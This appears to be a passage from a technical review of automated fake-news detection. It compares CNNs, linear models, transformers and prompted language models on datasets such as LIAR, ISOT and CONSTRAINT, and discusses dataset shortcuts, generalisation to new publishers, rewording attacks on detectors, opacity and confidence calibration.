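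The accuracy of a method varies widely between datasets. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) trained 17 detectors on COVID-19 posts and on LIAR with all six grades. A linear support vector machine was 92% accurate on the posts and 24% on LIAR. Llama, a large language model further trained on the same texts, was 94% and 25% accurate. In *An explainable approach to fake news detection using PSO and mutual information*, Shehu, Teal and colleagues (2026) selected a small set of features from word embeddings and simple measures such as text length and the number of exclamation marks. Their classifier was 99.99% accurate on ISOT, the collection Verma examined, and 85.21% accurate on articles from a BuzzFeed dataset.

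Shehu and colleagues report that FakeBERT, a hybrid of BERT and a CNN, was 98.90% accurate on a balanced set of real and fake news. *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* used FakeBERT to sort COVID-19 rumours into false, unverified and true, and it labelled about 76% of the 1,436 test items correctly. Its F1 was 0.88 for false rumours but only 0.62 for unverified and 0.64 for true ones.

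### Linear models and LSTMs on the same data

A linear word model gives each word or short phrase one weight and adds up the weights of those that occur in the text. It usually scales the weights by TF-IDF, a formula that gives more influence to words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. The model has no filters or embeddings, so comparing it with a CNN indicates how much the CNN gains from them. In the next table, the first row gives accuracies from Wang, the next three from the benchmark study, and the last two from the 2026 COVID-19 study. Each row compares models on the same test texts.

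| Dataset | Best linear word model | CNN | Bidirectional LSTM | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR, six grades | 25.5% | 27.0% | 23.3% | – |
| LIAR, two classes | 60% | 58% | 58% | 62% |
| Fake or Real News | 86% | 86% | 85% | 98% |
| Combined Corpus | 93% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| CONSTRAINT | 95.8% | 91.7% | 91.7% | – |
| COVID19-FNIR | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.5% | – |

The CNN beats the linear model only on the original LIAR task, and only by the 19 statements already mentioned. The two tie on the article collections, where the benchmark study's linear model was naive Bayes, which estimates how much more often each term occurs in one class than in the other. Naive Bayes was 82% accurate on Fake or Real News and 91% on the Combined Corpus when it used single words. When it used word pairs, it matched the CNN's 86% and 93%. Naive Bayes could therefore reach most of the CNN's accuracy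 with single words, and the rest by counting pairs of neighbouring words.

*A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* concludes that neural networks generally outperform traditional models, but most of its traditional models were weak because they received only a few summary measures, such as word counts, average word length and sentiment. A support vector machine given these measures was 71% accurate on the Combined Corpus, 22 points behind the CNN. In a paper that used this as its only baseline, the whole 22 points could appear to be the benefit of deep learning, although naive Bayes with word pairs had no such gap.

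The linear model's four-point lead on CONSTRAINT probably overstates its advantage. The linear model, a support vector machine, trained on 8,557 posts, including the validation set, while the CNN trained on 6,417. The CNN also made only two passes over its data and started with random embeddings instead of the pre-trained ones that helped so much in Kim's tests on film reviews. However, the linear model used sequences of three to five letters as well as words, which helps with hashtags and unusual spellings, while a word-based CNN lacks that information. On COVID19-FNIR, where all models trained on the same texts, the linear model was ahead by about two texts in a test set of 1,088.

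LSTMs have no consistent advantage over CNNs either. The bidirectional LSTM scored two points higher than the CNN on the Combined Corpus, the largest collection, and the same or slightly lower on the others. Combining the two designs did not reliably help. In *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, a CNN followed by an LSTM was the best single network on COVID19-FNIR but the second worst of five on CONSTRAINT. Averaging the outputs of all five networks gave an F1 of 0.927 on CONSTRAINT, compared with 0.917 for the CNN alone, but this was three points below the linear support vector machine.

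CNNs perform well at detecting fake news, scoring above 90% on many collections. But when a linear word model can match a CNN's score, that score is mainly evidence that the collection is easy to separate by vocabulary.

*A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) used an even simpler check, giving a classifier only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, excluding function words such as "the". The paper flagged six datasets of claims and six of longer texts because these words alone predicted the labels suspiciously well.

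### Transformers and large language models

Transformers are more accurate than CNNs on most of these collections. In the benchmark study, RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pre-training, beat the CNN by three points on the Combined Corpus, four on two-class LIAR and twelve on Fake or Real News. The last gap is probably the largest because Fake or Real News has only 6,335 articles. Pre-training reduces the number of labelled examples RoBERTa needs. It passed 90% accuracy with 500 training articles, while naive Bayes and the bidirectional LSTM stayed below 90% with fewer than 5,000. This helps in languages for which nobody has labelled a large collection.

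BERT reached 98.31% accuracy on CONSTRAINT in a study by Pavlov and Mirceva, cited by Shehu and colleagues, against about 92% for the CNN and 96% for the linear model in the 2026 comparison. The gaps are approximate because the experiments were separate. *A Large Language Model (LLM) Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Arif, Fodeh-Jarad and colleagues, 2026) compared seven transformers on 6,420 COVID-19 tweets, and the best, GPT-2, was 96% accurate. CONSTRAINT's original training set has the same number of tweets. If they are the same tweets, GPT-2 did about as well as the linear support vector machine, though with roughly half as much training data and a different test set. All seven transformers date from 2018 or 2019, so these results are weak evidence of how newer ones would perform.

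Other recent comparisons found smaller differences. On the COVID-19 posts that Das and Dodge used, the linear support vector machine was 92.1% accurate, an LSTM 92.4%, BERT 93.0% and Llama 93.9%. They also list a "CNN" at 92.0%, but the layers they describe include no convolution, so that figure is not good evidence about CNNs. In *A Hybrid Attention Framework for Fake News Detection with Large Language Models* (2025), F1 on one dataset was 0.891 for a word-based random forest, which combines many decision trees, 0.905 for a bidirectional LSTM and 0.930 for RoBERTa.

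Better language models have not made LIAR easy. The best six-grade accuracy from text alone cited in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* is 34.5%, from 2020. In Das and Dodge's tests five years later, T5, another transformer, was the most accurate model on LIAR at 27.4%, close to the 27.0% of Wang's CNN. A better language model helps little if the label depends on economic statistics or a politician's voting record.

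Researchers fine-tuned all these transformers by adjusting their weights on labelled examples from the relevant collection. A language model fine-tuned this way is a classifier, like a CNN. Before fine-tuning, BERT's accuracy on CONSTRAINT was 34.57%, presumably because its output layer had not yet been trained to associate the right output with "fake".

A prompted language model has had no such training on the collection. It is asked to judge whether an article is true, and relies on its general training, which may include relevant facts but not events after its training data end. If the model can also search the web, it can compare the article's claims with current evidence, which neither a CNN nor a fine-tuned classifier does. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says that language models can be fine-tuned for detection and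 can assist with fact-checking, but warns that they sometimes produce false statements that sound authoritative.

The scores of fine-tuned models are therefore a poor guide to how well a model can do when it is prompted or can search online. A fair test would also need new claims, because PolitiFact publishes its ratings. A language model might reproduce the rating of a LIAR statement from its training data, or find it online, without assessing any evidence.

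### Speed, cost and hardware

CNNs are small and fast. The neural networks in *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* had between 420,000 and 540,000 weights, including embeddings. The CNN had 64 filters for each of three widths (three, four and five words), and each word's embedding had 64 numbers, so the filters accounted for only 49,344 weights. Training took a few seconds on an ordinary processor without a graphics card.

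BERT has 110 million weights, more than 200 times as many. The benchmark study gives the time for one pass through the Combined Corpus's training articles on an Nvidia Tesla T4, a graphics card for data centres, and the memory needed to classify articles afterwards:

| Model | Weights | Training time per pass | Graphics memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 36 minutes | 2.5 GB |
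| BERT | 110 million | 52 minutes | 3.0 GB |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 67 minutes | 3.1 GB |

RoBERTa would have taken about eleven hours to complete the maximum of ten passes. These times can't be compared directly with the CNN's few seconds, because the Combined Corpus has about ten times as many training texts as CONSTRAINT and they are much longer. Still, the difference in hardware matters to a small publisher or a volunteer project. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is a compromise. It was 93% accurate on the Combined Corpus, no better than the CNN, but 95% accurate on Fake or Real News, nine points better than the CNN.

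Linear models need even less computing power than CNNs and are often as accurate, which weakens the case for choosing a CNN to save computing power. The benchmark study recommends naive Bayes with word pairs to organisations that have plenty of labelled articles but little computing power. An organisation with a graphics card can usually get higher accuracy from a transformer. CNNs remain useful where a small network has to combine text with other inputs, such as images, which linear word models handle less easily. Adding a CNN to BERT doesn't save computing power, since BERT still has to process every article.

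### Weaknesses in the reported scores

Many papers report a single score for each model and so ignore the role of chance in training. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained each of nine models 100 times on up to three tasks, including fake news detection with LIAR. They changed only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Linear models gave stable results, but the standard deviation of F1 was above 0.075 for nine of the eleven combinations of transformer and task. Some of the training runs may have failed because Yuan and Zobel did not tune the transformers separately for each task. They tested no CNNs. In the 2026 COVID-19 study, the CNN's F1 on CONSTRAINT had a standard deviation of only 0.005, but over three runs.

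A detector can also be fairly accurate without being able to distinguish true statements from false ones. In one of Yuan and Zobel's tests on LIAR, RoBERTa was 67% accurate, but its recall averaged over the classes was 0.50. A two-class detector that gives every statement the same label has the same average recall. Shehu and colleagues cite an accuracy of 67.88% on LIAR for a combination of three transformers, but readers can't judge such a figure without knowing the proportions of the classes.

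The benchmark study's detailed results give one network with attention an accuracy of 57% on the two-class version of LIAR, but its summary gives 75% and ranks the network best on that dataset. The digits were probably swapped in the summary, since the network's precision and recall are both 0.57. A later paper that copied the 75% would be comparing its own detector with an incorrect figure.

Duplicates are another problem, because a model can classify them correctly by memorising them. Verma found that 19.4% of the test articles in an ordinary random split of ISOT also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the duplicates and two other obvious giveaways lowered a linear model's F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981, and a fine-tuned DistilBERT scored 0.999 on the cleaned articles. The duplicates had therefore inflated the score slightly, but nearly all of it came from other differences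 between the fake and real articles.

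## What the training data teach the network, and where that fails

A CNN learns whatever separates the two classes in its training set. In most large collections, that is the website an article came from.

### Labels that belong to websites

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, distinguish between labels that experts give to single claims, whole articles and publishers. Claim labels are the most exact, but each one takes an expert's time. There are far fewer publishers than articles, so researchers can label millions of articles with little expert time by copying each publisher's rating onto all its articles.

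Some of the labels copied from outlets to their articles are wrong. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 2018 Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was reliable and much like the BBC's on the same day, but it is labelled "unreliable" because Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, scores the Daily Mail low for factual reporting.

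Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from different kinds of publisher and judged each one individually. They found 30 that probably or almost certainly lacked credibility, and 26 of these came from publishers rated as questionable or as promoting conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. A publisher's rating is therefore some evidence about its articles in general, but weak evidence about any particular one. The ratings also depend on who makes them. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 248 papers on misinformation detection, report that Bozarth and colleagues found the share of misinformation in one collection of 2016 election news to be anywhere from 2% to 40%, depending on which reference site they used.

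When every article from a site has the same label, a network can succeed by recognising the site, which is a bigger problem than wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues tested this on NELA, a collection of articles taken directly from news outlets. When they split the articles at random, so that most sites appeared in both the training and test sets, RoBERTa was 96.9% accurate. When all the test articles came from sites absent from training, its accuracy averaged 80.4%, where guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy varied widely with the choice of sites, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points over five splits. The drop was larger when the new sites differed more from those in training.

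Labelling articles individually doesn't remove all shortcuts. FakeNewsNet takes its labels from fact-checkers, including GossipCop, which checked celebrity gossip. Zhou and colleagues found that the headline words most indicative of unreliable news in this dataset included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Such words are dataset artefacts, which separate the classes in one dataset but have nothing to do with truth. A linear model that used only the headlines was about 78% accurate, compared with 81% for a BERT model that used the whole article.

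### ISOT and the Reuters signature

ISOT is an extreme case of labelling by source. All of its 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake articles come from sites that PolitiFact, Wikipedia and similar sources had flagged. Verma found "(Reuters)" in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A program that only looked for "(Reuters)" would label 99.6% of the collection correctly.

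*FakeSwarm* (2023) describes removing the source from each text for this reason, but also says that the articles' subject categories don't help to separate the classes. Verma, however, found that a classifier using only the subject categories made no errors, because the real articles fall under two subjects and the fake ones under six others.

Some developers leave the name Reuters in the articles. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, whose CNN was trained on ISOT, shows a real article that still contains the notice "reuters has not edited the statements or confirmed their accuracy".

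Removing the name alone lowered the F1 of Verma's linear model by half a point. F1 was still 0.981 on the fully cleaned articles, and Verma then looked for the cues that remained in them. Deleting the 100 most heavily weighted words from the vocabulary lowered F1 to 0.960, and deleting 1,000 lowered it to 0.926. F1 was 0.93 with only 543 training articles, and the same with headlines alone.

The deleted words included "said", "video", "featured", "getty" and the names of weekdays. Reuters attributes statements with "said" and names the day an event happened, while many websites label pictures "featured image" and credit Getty Images. These habits come from editorial routines and publishing software, and they affect too many words for a developer to remove their traces by deleting a list of words.

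Verma explains formally why training doesn't correct this. Suppose an article consists of a publisher's signature *s* and the content *c* that makes it true or false. In ISOT, no publisher supplied both real and fake articles, so *s* alone determines the label. A rule based on *c* and a rule based on *s* can both have zero training error, and nothing in training favours the one based on *c*. Training tends to produce the rule that is easier to learn, and house style is much easier to learn than factual accuracy. More articles from the same sites, or a larger network, would not change this. The dataset would need true and false articles from the same publishers.

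Xiao and Mayer repeated a 2021 experiment by Nasir and colleagues, using a hybrid of a CNN and a recurrent network. The hybrid was 99.5% accurate on the ISOT dataset and 98.7% accurate on a scrubbed version of it. Xiao and Mayer then tested it on excerpts they collected in May 2023 from 100 Reuters articles and 100 New York Times articles. It was 72.7% accurate on the Reuters excerpts and 67.3% accurate on the New York Times excerpts. All of these articles were true, so the detector labelled about 27% of the new Reuters articles fake, even though every real article in its training set came from Reuters. The excerpts were short, some were about science or entertainment, and all were at least five years newer than the training articles, so the test doesn't show which difference lowered accuracy.

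Xiao and Mayer changed names, figures or verbs in half of the articles, which made them false without altering their style. Accuracy fell to 50.7% on the Reuters set and 49.2% on the New York Times set, no better than chance. Schuster and colleagues had obtained much the same result with Grover by inserting negations.

### The MIT study and its hold-out topic

O'Brien and colleagues were more careful about these problems than most. Their fake articles came from a Kaggle collection of about 12,000 articles from 244 websites blacklisted by the browser extension BS Detector. Their real articles included 9,000 from The Guardian and more than 2,000 from The New York Times. All of the articles appeared between 26 October and 25 November 2016, a period that included the US presidential election.

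They accepted that some labels would be wrong and expected the network to treat those articles as noise. Allcott and Gentzkow's check of articles from fake news sites suggests that many of the labels may have been wrong.

O'Brien and colleagues also removed text that could reveal an article's source, such as "Share on Facebook" and the greeting that opened a daily briefing in the real articles, and "Follow us on" and "TRENDING" in the fake ones. They deleted authors' names, titles, dates, digits, links and any word missing from an English spelling dictionary, then discarded duplicates and incomplete articles. This left 16,400 of about 24,000 articles.

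The network followed Kim's design, with 1,000 numbers per embedding and 128 filters that each covered three words. Filters that covered two or four words did not work as well.

Cleaning could not remove the difference in subject matter. "Hillary" and "Wikileaks" were more common in the fake articles, and "football" was more common in the real ones. A network could use such words to classify articles without learning anything about how fake news is written. The researchers therefore chose "Trump" as a hold-out topic. They removed all 4,416 articles that contained the word from the training data and used them only for testing.

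Accuracy was 93.5% on 4,000 articles chosen at random but 87.7% on the "Trump" articles, so the error rate nearly doubled. Both figures are averages, and the "Trump" figure comes from five networks with different starting weights. The reported variation between networks was less than one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The training sets were also similar in size, at about 12,000 articles each. On the random articles, the network had gained accuracy by learning which subjects were common in fake news.

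Most of the accuracy remained, however, so the network had also learned something that applied to articles about Trump. This is limited evidence, because any election article that mentioned only Clinton or the Republican Party stayed in the training set. The paper also doesn't give the proportion of fake articles among those about Trump, so readers can't compare the network's accuracy with that of a program that always gives the same label.

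The "Trump" articles used in the test also came from the same blacklisted sites, the same two newspapers, and the same month as the training articles. Preslav Nakov, a researcher who was not involved in the study, asked in MIT News how anyone could make sure that such a system would not learn that real news must be written like these two newspapers.

The study's word lists give some reason for this worry. Before cleaning, about four-fifths of the real articles came from The Guardian, a British newspaper, and the adjectives that helped the network recognise real news included the British spelling "sombre". The lists for fake news included "courtesy" and "translated", which could have come from the credits under articles. The 87.7% therefore measures how well the detector works on a new subject in familiar outlets, and the detector may do much worse on an honest local newspaper.

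### New topics, publishers, years and datasets

Verhoeven and colleagues changed these conditions separately. They collected 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, released between 2017 and 2022, and labelled each with its publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. They removed duplicates and masked web links, Twitter handles and publishers' references to themselves. Then they trained DeBERTa, a transformer, keeping most of its weights fixed.

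They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is less sensitive than F1 to the mix of classes. If TP, TN, FP and FN stand for the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The invented detector in the first section, which was 89% accurate on 1,000 articles, has an MCC of 0.56.

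Verma used two other measures that don't depend on a threshold. Average precision summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 if every fake article scores higher than every real one. AUC is the probability that a random fake article scores higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The table also includes a test by Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*. They trained SheepDog, a transformer detector, on PolitiFact articles and tested it on LUN, a collection of real news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

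| What changed | Detector | Measure | Familiar | New | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic ("Trump") | CNN | Accuracy | 93.5% | 87.7% | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Subject within ISOT | Linear | Average precision | 1.00 | 0.95 | Verma |
| Subject within ISOT | DistilBERT | Average precision | 1.00 | 0.87 | Verma |
| Topic | DeBERTa | MCC | 0.46 | 0.38 | Verhoeven and colleagues |
| Publisher | DeBERTa | MCC | 0.48 | 0.37 | Verhoeven and colleagues |
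| Publisher | RoBERTa | Accuracy | 96.9% | 80.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Year | DeBERTa | MCC | 0.46 | 0.33 | Verhoeven and colleagues |
| Dataset (PolitiFact to LUN) | SheepDog | Accuracy | 90% | 67% | Tahmasebi and colleagues |
| Dataset (ISOT to LIAR) | Linear and DistilBERT | AUC | 1.00 | 0.54–0.57 | Verma |

The two ISOT rows for subject show that a more powerful model can lose more performance on new subjects. DistilBERT was slightly better than the linear model on familiar subjects and clearly worse on new ones. At its usual threshold, it labelled almost every article on the new subjects fake, and its F1 was 0.26. Part of the low score came from a poor threshold, since only 12% of the test articles were fake. With the original mix of fake and real articles restored, its F1 was still only 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the linear model.

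The developer would have had no warning of the problem, because the validation articles covered the same subjects as the training articles. Verma chose the version of DistilBERT that did best on the validation set, as is usual, and its F1 there was 0.9995. Verma repeated the experiment with four more random seeds and got similar results. The subject labels may also stand for particular sites or periods of collection, so topic alone may not explain the fall.

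Testing a model on articles from a later period than its training data often lowered performance only slightly. When Verma trained the linear model on earlier ISOT articles and tested it on later ones, average precision fell only from 0.9995 to 0.996. Publishers kept their house styles over those two years, so testing on later articles did not expose the shortcut. In the larger collection, a DeBERTa model trained on articles from 2020 had an MCC of 0.47 on articles from 2021 and 0.45 on articles from 2022, about the same as on articles from 2020. Most of the average loss came from tests where the training and test years were further apart, particularly tests on 2017 articles. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that differences in how each year's articles were collected caused this loss.

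In this test, a model trained without any articles about the COVID-19 pandemic did no worse on pandemic articles (MCC of 0.46) than on familiar events (0.43), presumably because established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else.

Performance fell most when the test publishers' politics differed from those of the training publishers. When Verhoeven and colleagues left all left-leaning publishers out of training, MCC fell from 0.49 on familiar publishers to 0.30 on the excluded ones. When they left out right-leaning publishers, it fell from 0.56 to 0.19. A detector trained mostly on one side's media could therefore be nearly useless on the other's.

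The worst result in the table comes from training on ISOT and testing on LIAR. All three of Verma's models were less accurate than a program that called every statement real. This test is harsh because LIAR consists of single statements, while ISOT's articles average 415 words. A fairer test would use whole articles from another source, as the LUN test did. SheepDog kept part of its accuracy on that test.

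### Attempts to train the shortcut away

*Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (2025) divides the remedies into two groups. Some give more weight to training examples that look alike across domains. Others change the features, so that the network relies less on anything specific to one domain.

The best-known method of the second kind is the event adversarial neural network, which Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) presented in *EANN*. It has three parts. A feature extractor turns the text and image of a social media post into a list of numbers, with a CNN for the text. A detector uses these numbers to predict whether the post is fake, and an event discriminator uses the same numbers to guess which news event the post is about. The discriminator is trained to guess well, while the extractor is trained to help the detector and hinder the discriminator. If L₁ is the detector's error,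 L₂ the discriminator's error and λ a constant, the extractor minimises

L₁ − λL₂

Features that mainly identify the event, such as the pooled score of a filter that responds to a hurricane's name, help the discriminator. Training therefore suppresses them unless they help the detector enough to compensate. Features common to fakes about many events should remain.

EANN outperformed earlier methods on posts from Twitter and the Chinese platform Weibo, and adding the discriminator improved both accuracy and F1. *MetaDetector* (2021) later used a text-only version of EANN and a plain text-CNN as baselines for detecting fake news about upcoming events. Its own method also uses adversarial training but gives some training examples more weight than others. It beat existing methods, especially when the new event differed greatly from earlier ones, but it needs unlabelled posts about the new event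 for training, and there may be few of them in the first hours.

*Evolving to the Future* (2024) instead models the bias separately. It averages the features of all posts about an event and trains a second network to predict labels from that average alone. Since every post about the event gives this network the same input, it can only learn how strongly the event itself predicts a "fake" or "real" label.

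These methods address events, which are only one source of the problem. In principle, a developer could train a discriminator to guess the publisher instead. But in ISOT, any feature that separates the classes also separates Reuters from the other sites, so removing all traces of Reuters would leave the detector with nothing to learn from. Verhoeven and colleagues consider these research directions promising but say nobody has tested them enough on large, varied collections.

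A more varied training set seems to help. Verhoeven and colleagues restricted the training set to the most prolific publisher in each rating category and repeated their test on unseen publishers. The gap in MCC between familiar and unseen publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the training sets still contained hundreds of thousands of articles. With two or three publishers per category, the gap shrank. ISOT has one publisher in its real class, and the MIT collection has two.

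Prompted language models need no training on the collection. On 28,000 articles, Verhoeven and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.52 for DeepSeek's reasoning model and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 0.41 for DeBERTa. In a separate test, the older, smaller Llama 3 8B had done much worse than DeBERTa. The reasoning models' responses often mentioned the reputations of publishers and people quoted in the articles. This knowledge is useful but may not extend to sites that appeared after the models were trained, so their results may be too optimistic for new publishers. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

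### Reworded news

Language models can rewrite a text in another tone at almost no cost. Producers of fake news can use them to make false reports sound sober, just as newsrooms can use them to polish true ones. To measure the effect on detectors, Tahmasebi and colleagues had a language model reword the articles in two test sets while keeping the facts. In their first experiment, the model made the real articles more negative and the fake ones more positive. The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over the two classes.

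| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, reworded | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.3 | 59.8 | 74.1 | 58.0 |
| SheepDog | 89.9 | 78.4 | 77.1 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 72.7 | 67.7 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted | 58.4 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 41.4 |

RoBERTa, the only one of these detectors trained in the ordinary way on labelled articles, had the largest drop in performance. SheepDog's drop was smaller, probably because its developers trained it on articles rewritten in various publishers' styles. A CNN would probably do worse on reworded articles too, since rewording changes many of the phrases its filters respond to, but Tahmasebi and colleagues did not test one.

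Some of the loss may come from errors in the reworded articles rather than from the detectors. An expert checked 30 of the reworded PolitiFact articles, ten in each tone. The facts were intact in all ten neutral versions but in only seven of the negative ones, mostly because the language model had altered quotations. Some articles labeled "real" in the first experiment may therefore no longer have been accurate. The PolitiFact test set was also small, with only 90 articles.

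In a second experiment, the researchers compared positive, negative and neutral versions of the same articles. The prompted Llama model had caught 22 of the fake PolitiFact articles in their original form. It missed ten of these after neutral rewording, but only four after positive rewording and two after negative. Of the about 45 real articles it had labelled correctly, it called five fake after neutral rewording and 12 or 13 after positive or negative rewording. The model was therefore more likely to label an article real when its tone was neutral, whether or not the article was true.

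SheepDog made the opposite error on GossipCop. After neutral rewording, it correctly identified 96% of the fake articles but only 7% of the real ones. A bias towards neutral tone can't explain this. SheepDog may have treated signs of machine writing as signs of fakery, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did, because the rewording changed both the tone and the author.

If that explanation is right, a newspaper that edits its copy with a language model could have accurate reports labelled fake. But the direction of the error on machine-written text depends on the detector and the data. On the same reworded GossipCop articles, the prompted Qwen model correctly labelled 99% of the real articles but only 4% of the fake ones. Even SheepDog correctly labelled 69% of the real articles in the neutral version of PolitiFact.

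Tahmasebi and colleagues propose a remedy called AdSent, which rewords every article in a neutral tone before classifying it, both in training and in use. On the neutral version of GossipCop, AdSent was 79% accurate, compared with 52% for SheepDog. This comparison favours AdSent because its training articles had been reworded in the same way as the test articles. On the original PolitiFact articles, both detectors were 90% accurate. AdSent also needs one large language model to rewrite each article and another to classify it, so it lacks the speed and low cost that make CNNs attractive.

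### What style can still detect

Style still helps identify some fake news. Producers who want quick attention may not bother to imitate professional reporting, so their articles can resemble one another across sites. Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa model was still about 80% accurate on sites that were not in its training data.

Verhoeven and colleagues tested whether their detector was merely recognising publishers. They trained the same model to name each article's publisher, and its MCC was only 0.18, with reasonable results only for the most prolific publishers. The detector's MCC of 0.46 on reliability therefore can't come entirely from recognising individual publishers. It must also have learned features that many unreliable publishers share.

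These features are most useful for detecting fakes that make little effort to resemble ordinary news. When Verhoeven and colleagues left conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers out of training, the model detected their articles almost as well as those from publishers it had trained on, with an MCC of 0.42 against 0.43. When they left out questionable sources instead, MCC fell from 0.43 to 0.23. The researchers suggest that questionable sources deliberately imitate reliable publishers, while conspiracy sites tend to cover different topics.

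However, some of the style that detectors learn is partisan. In the same collection, subjective and emotional writing was related more closely to a publisher's political leaning than to its reliability. The model's estimated accuracy was 93% for reliable publishers in the political centre, 86% for those on the left and 79% for those on the right. The odds of a correct classification also nearly doubled with every tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles, so small and new outlets were the most likely to be mislabelled.

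## Why the verdict is opaque to readers

An outlet whose accurate report is labelled "fake" will want to know why. In one sense, a complete answer exists, because anyone with the network's weights could calculate the score by hand, as in the "shocking truth" example, and get the same result every time. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* describes such networks as "not opaque at all" in this sense, but distinguishes two things that people may still fail to understand: how a trained network gets from an input to an output, and how training produced that network.

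### What is hidden, and from whom

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, gave three reasons why algorithms are opaque. Their owners keep them secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to read them, and the calculations are too large for a person to reason through, even with access and training.

Secrecy affects readers and accused authors, as well as moderators whose employer buys the detector from another company, but not the developer. A secret model may be simple. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The tool's documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company released it.

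People usually defend secrecy by arguing that writers who knew a detector's weights could word their stories to evade it. In the worked example, adding "officials said" lowered the probability of "fake" from 0.95 to 0.82. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, because gaming a good measure of quality would require improving quality. Writers can game a detector that judges wording without improving the story, since attributing a false story to officials doesn't make it true.

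Publishing the weights would end the secrecy but would help few readers directly. A network of Kim's size has 360,902 learned numbers besides its embeddings, and they mean nothing to a person who doesn't know what a filter is. But a journalist or outside researcher with that knowledge could examine a published detector on readers' behalf.

Scale is a problem for developers too. With 300 filters and a single output layer, a developer can print the phrase each filter selected and the amount it added to the score. The list is complete, because these amounts plus one constant add up exactly to the score. But nobody can keep 300 items in mind, and many of the phrases will be accidental, like "looking and offers". The list also doesn't show why a phrase has its effect, because that depends on the thousands of articles used in training.

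Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) give a rough measure of this scale in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*. They trained CNNs with 150 filters and an extra layer of 150 units before the output, then built decision trees to imitate them. A decision tree reaches a label through a series of yes-or-no questions, here about whether a filter's pooled score is above some value. For a CNN that sorted Amazon reviews into favourable and unfavourable, the two trees (one per class) had 5,535 and 5,537 nodes, yet their agreement with the CNN, measured as F1, was only 0.85. For a CNN that sorted scientific abstracts into computer science, mathematics and physics, trees of 325 to 565 nodes reached 0.89. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute the difference to the task, because single keywords often reveal an abstract's subject, while many reviews mention both good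 and bad points.

The trees approximate only the layers after pooling, so their node counts leave out the filters and embeddings. But node counts can also exaggerate complexity. The review trees were trained on 100,000 texts and the abstract trees on 6,000, and a tree with more examples can grow more branches. Trees also represent sums inefficiently, so even a linear model with 150 inputs might need a very large tree. A bigger tree doesn't mean a better network either, since a less accurate review CNN, which the researchers deliberately trained too briefly, needed about 6,400 nodes per tree.

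### What a confidence of 95% means

Many detectors display a confidence with the label, which may seem to make up for the missing reasons. A reader who sees "fake, 95%" will probably assume that such labels are right 95 times in 100. The sigmoid and softmax functions ensure that the output looks like a probability, but not that it matches how often the detector is right. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of correct labels equals the confidence. For example, 80% of the labels with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

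Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector labels 1,000 articles and reports only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Articles | Correct labels | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 260 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A reader would expect 30 wrong labels among the 600 confident ones, but there are 90. The expected calibration error averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of articles in each group: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Real detectors give many different scores, so researchers first group them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0.

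Ordinary training encourages overconfidence. Raising the correct label's probability from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the training error, even though the network already had the label right. Once a network classifies nearly all its training articles correctly, larger weights can therefore still lower the error. In the worked example, doubling both output weights would raise the fake score from 1.5 to 3 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.95, with no new evidence. An image classifier trained by Mukhoti and colleagues became more confident during training, even about the test images it got wrong.

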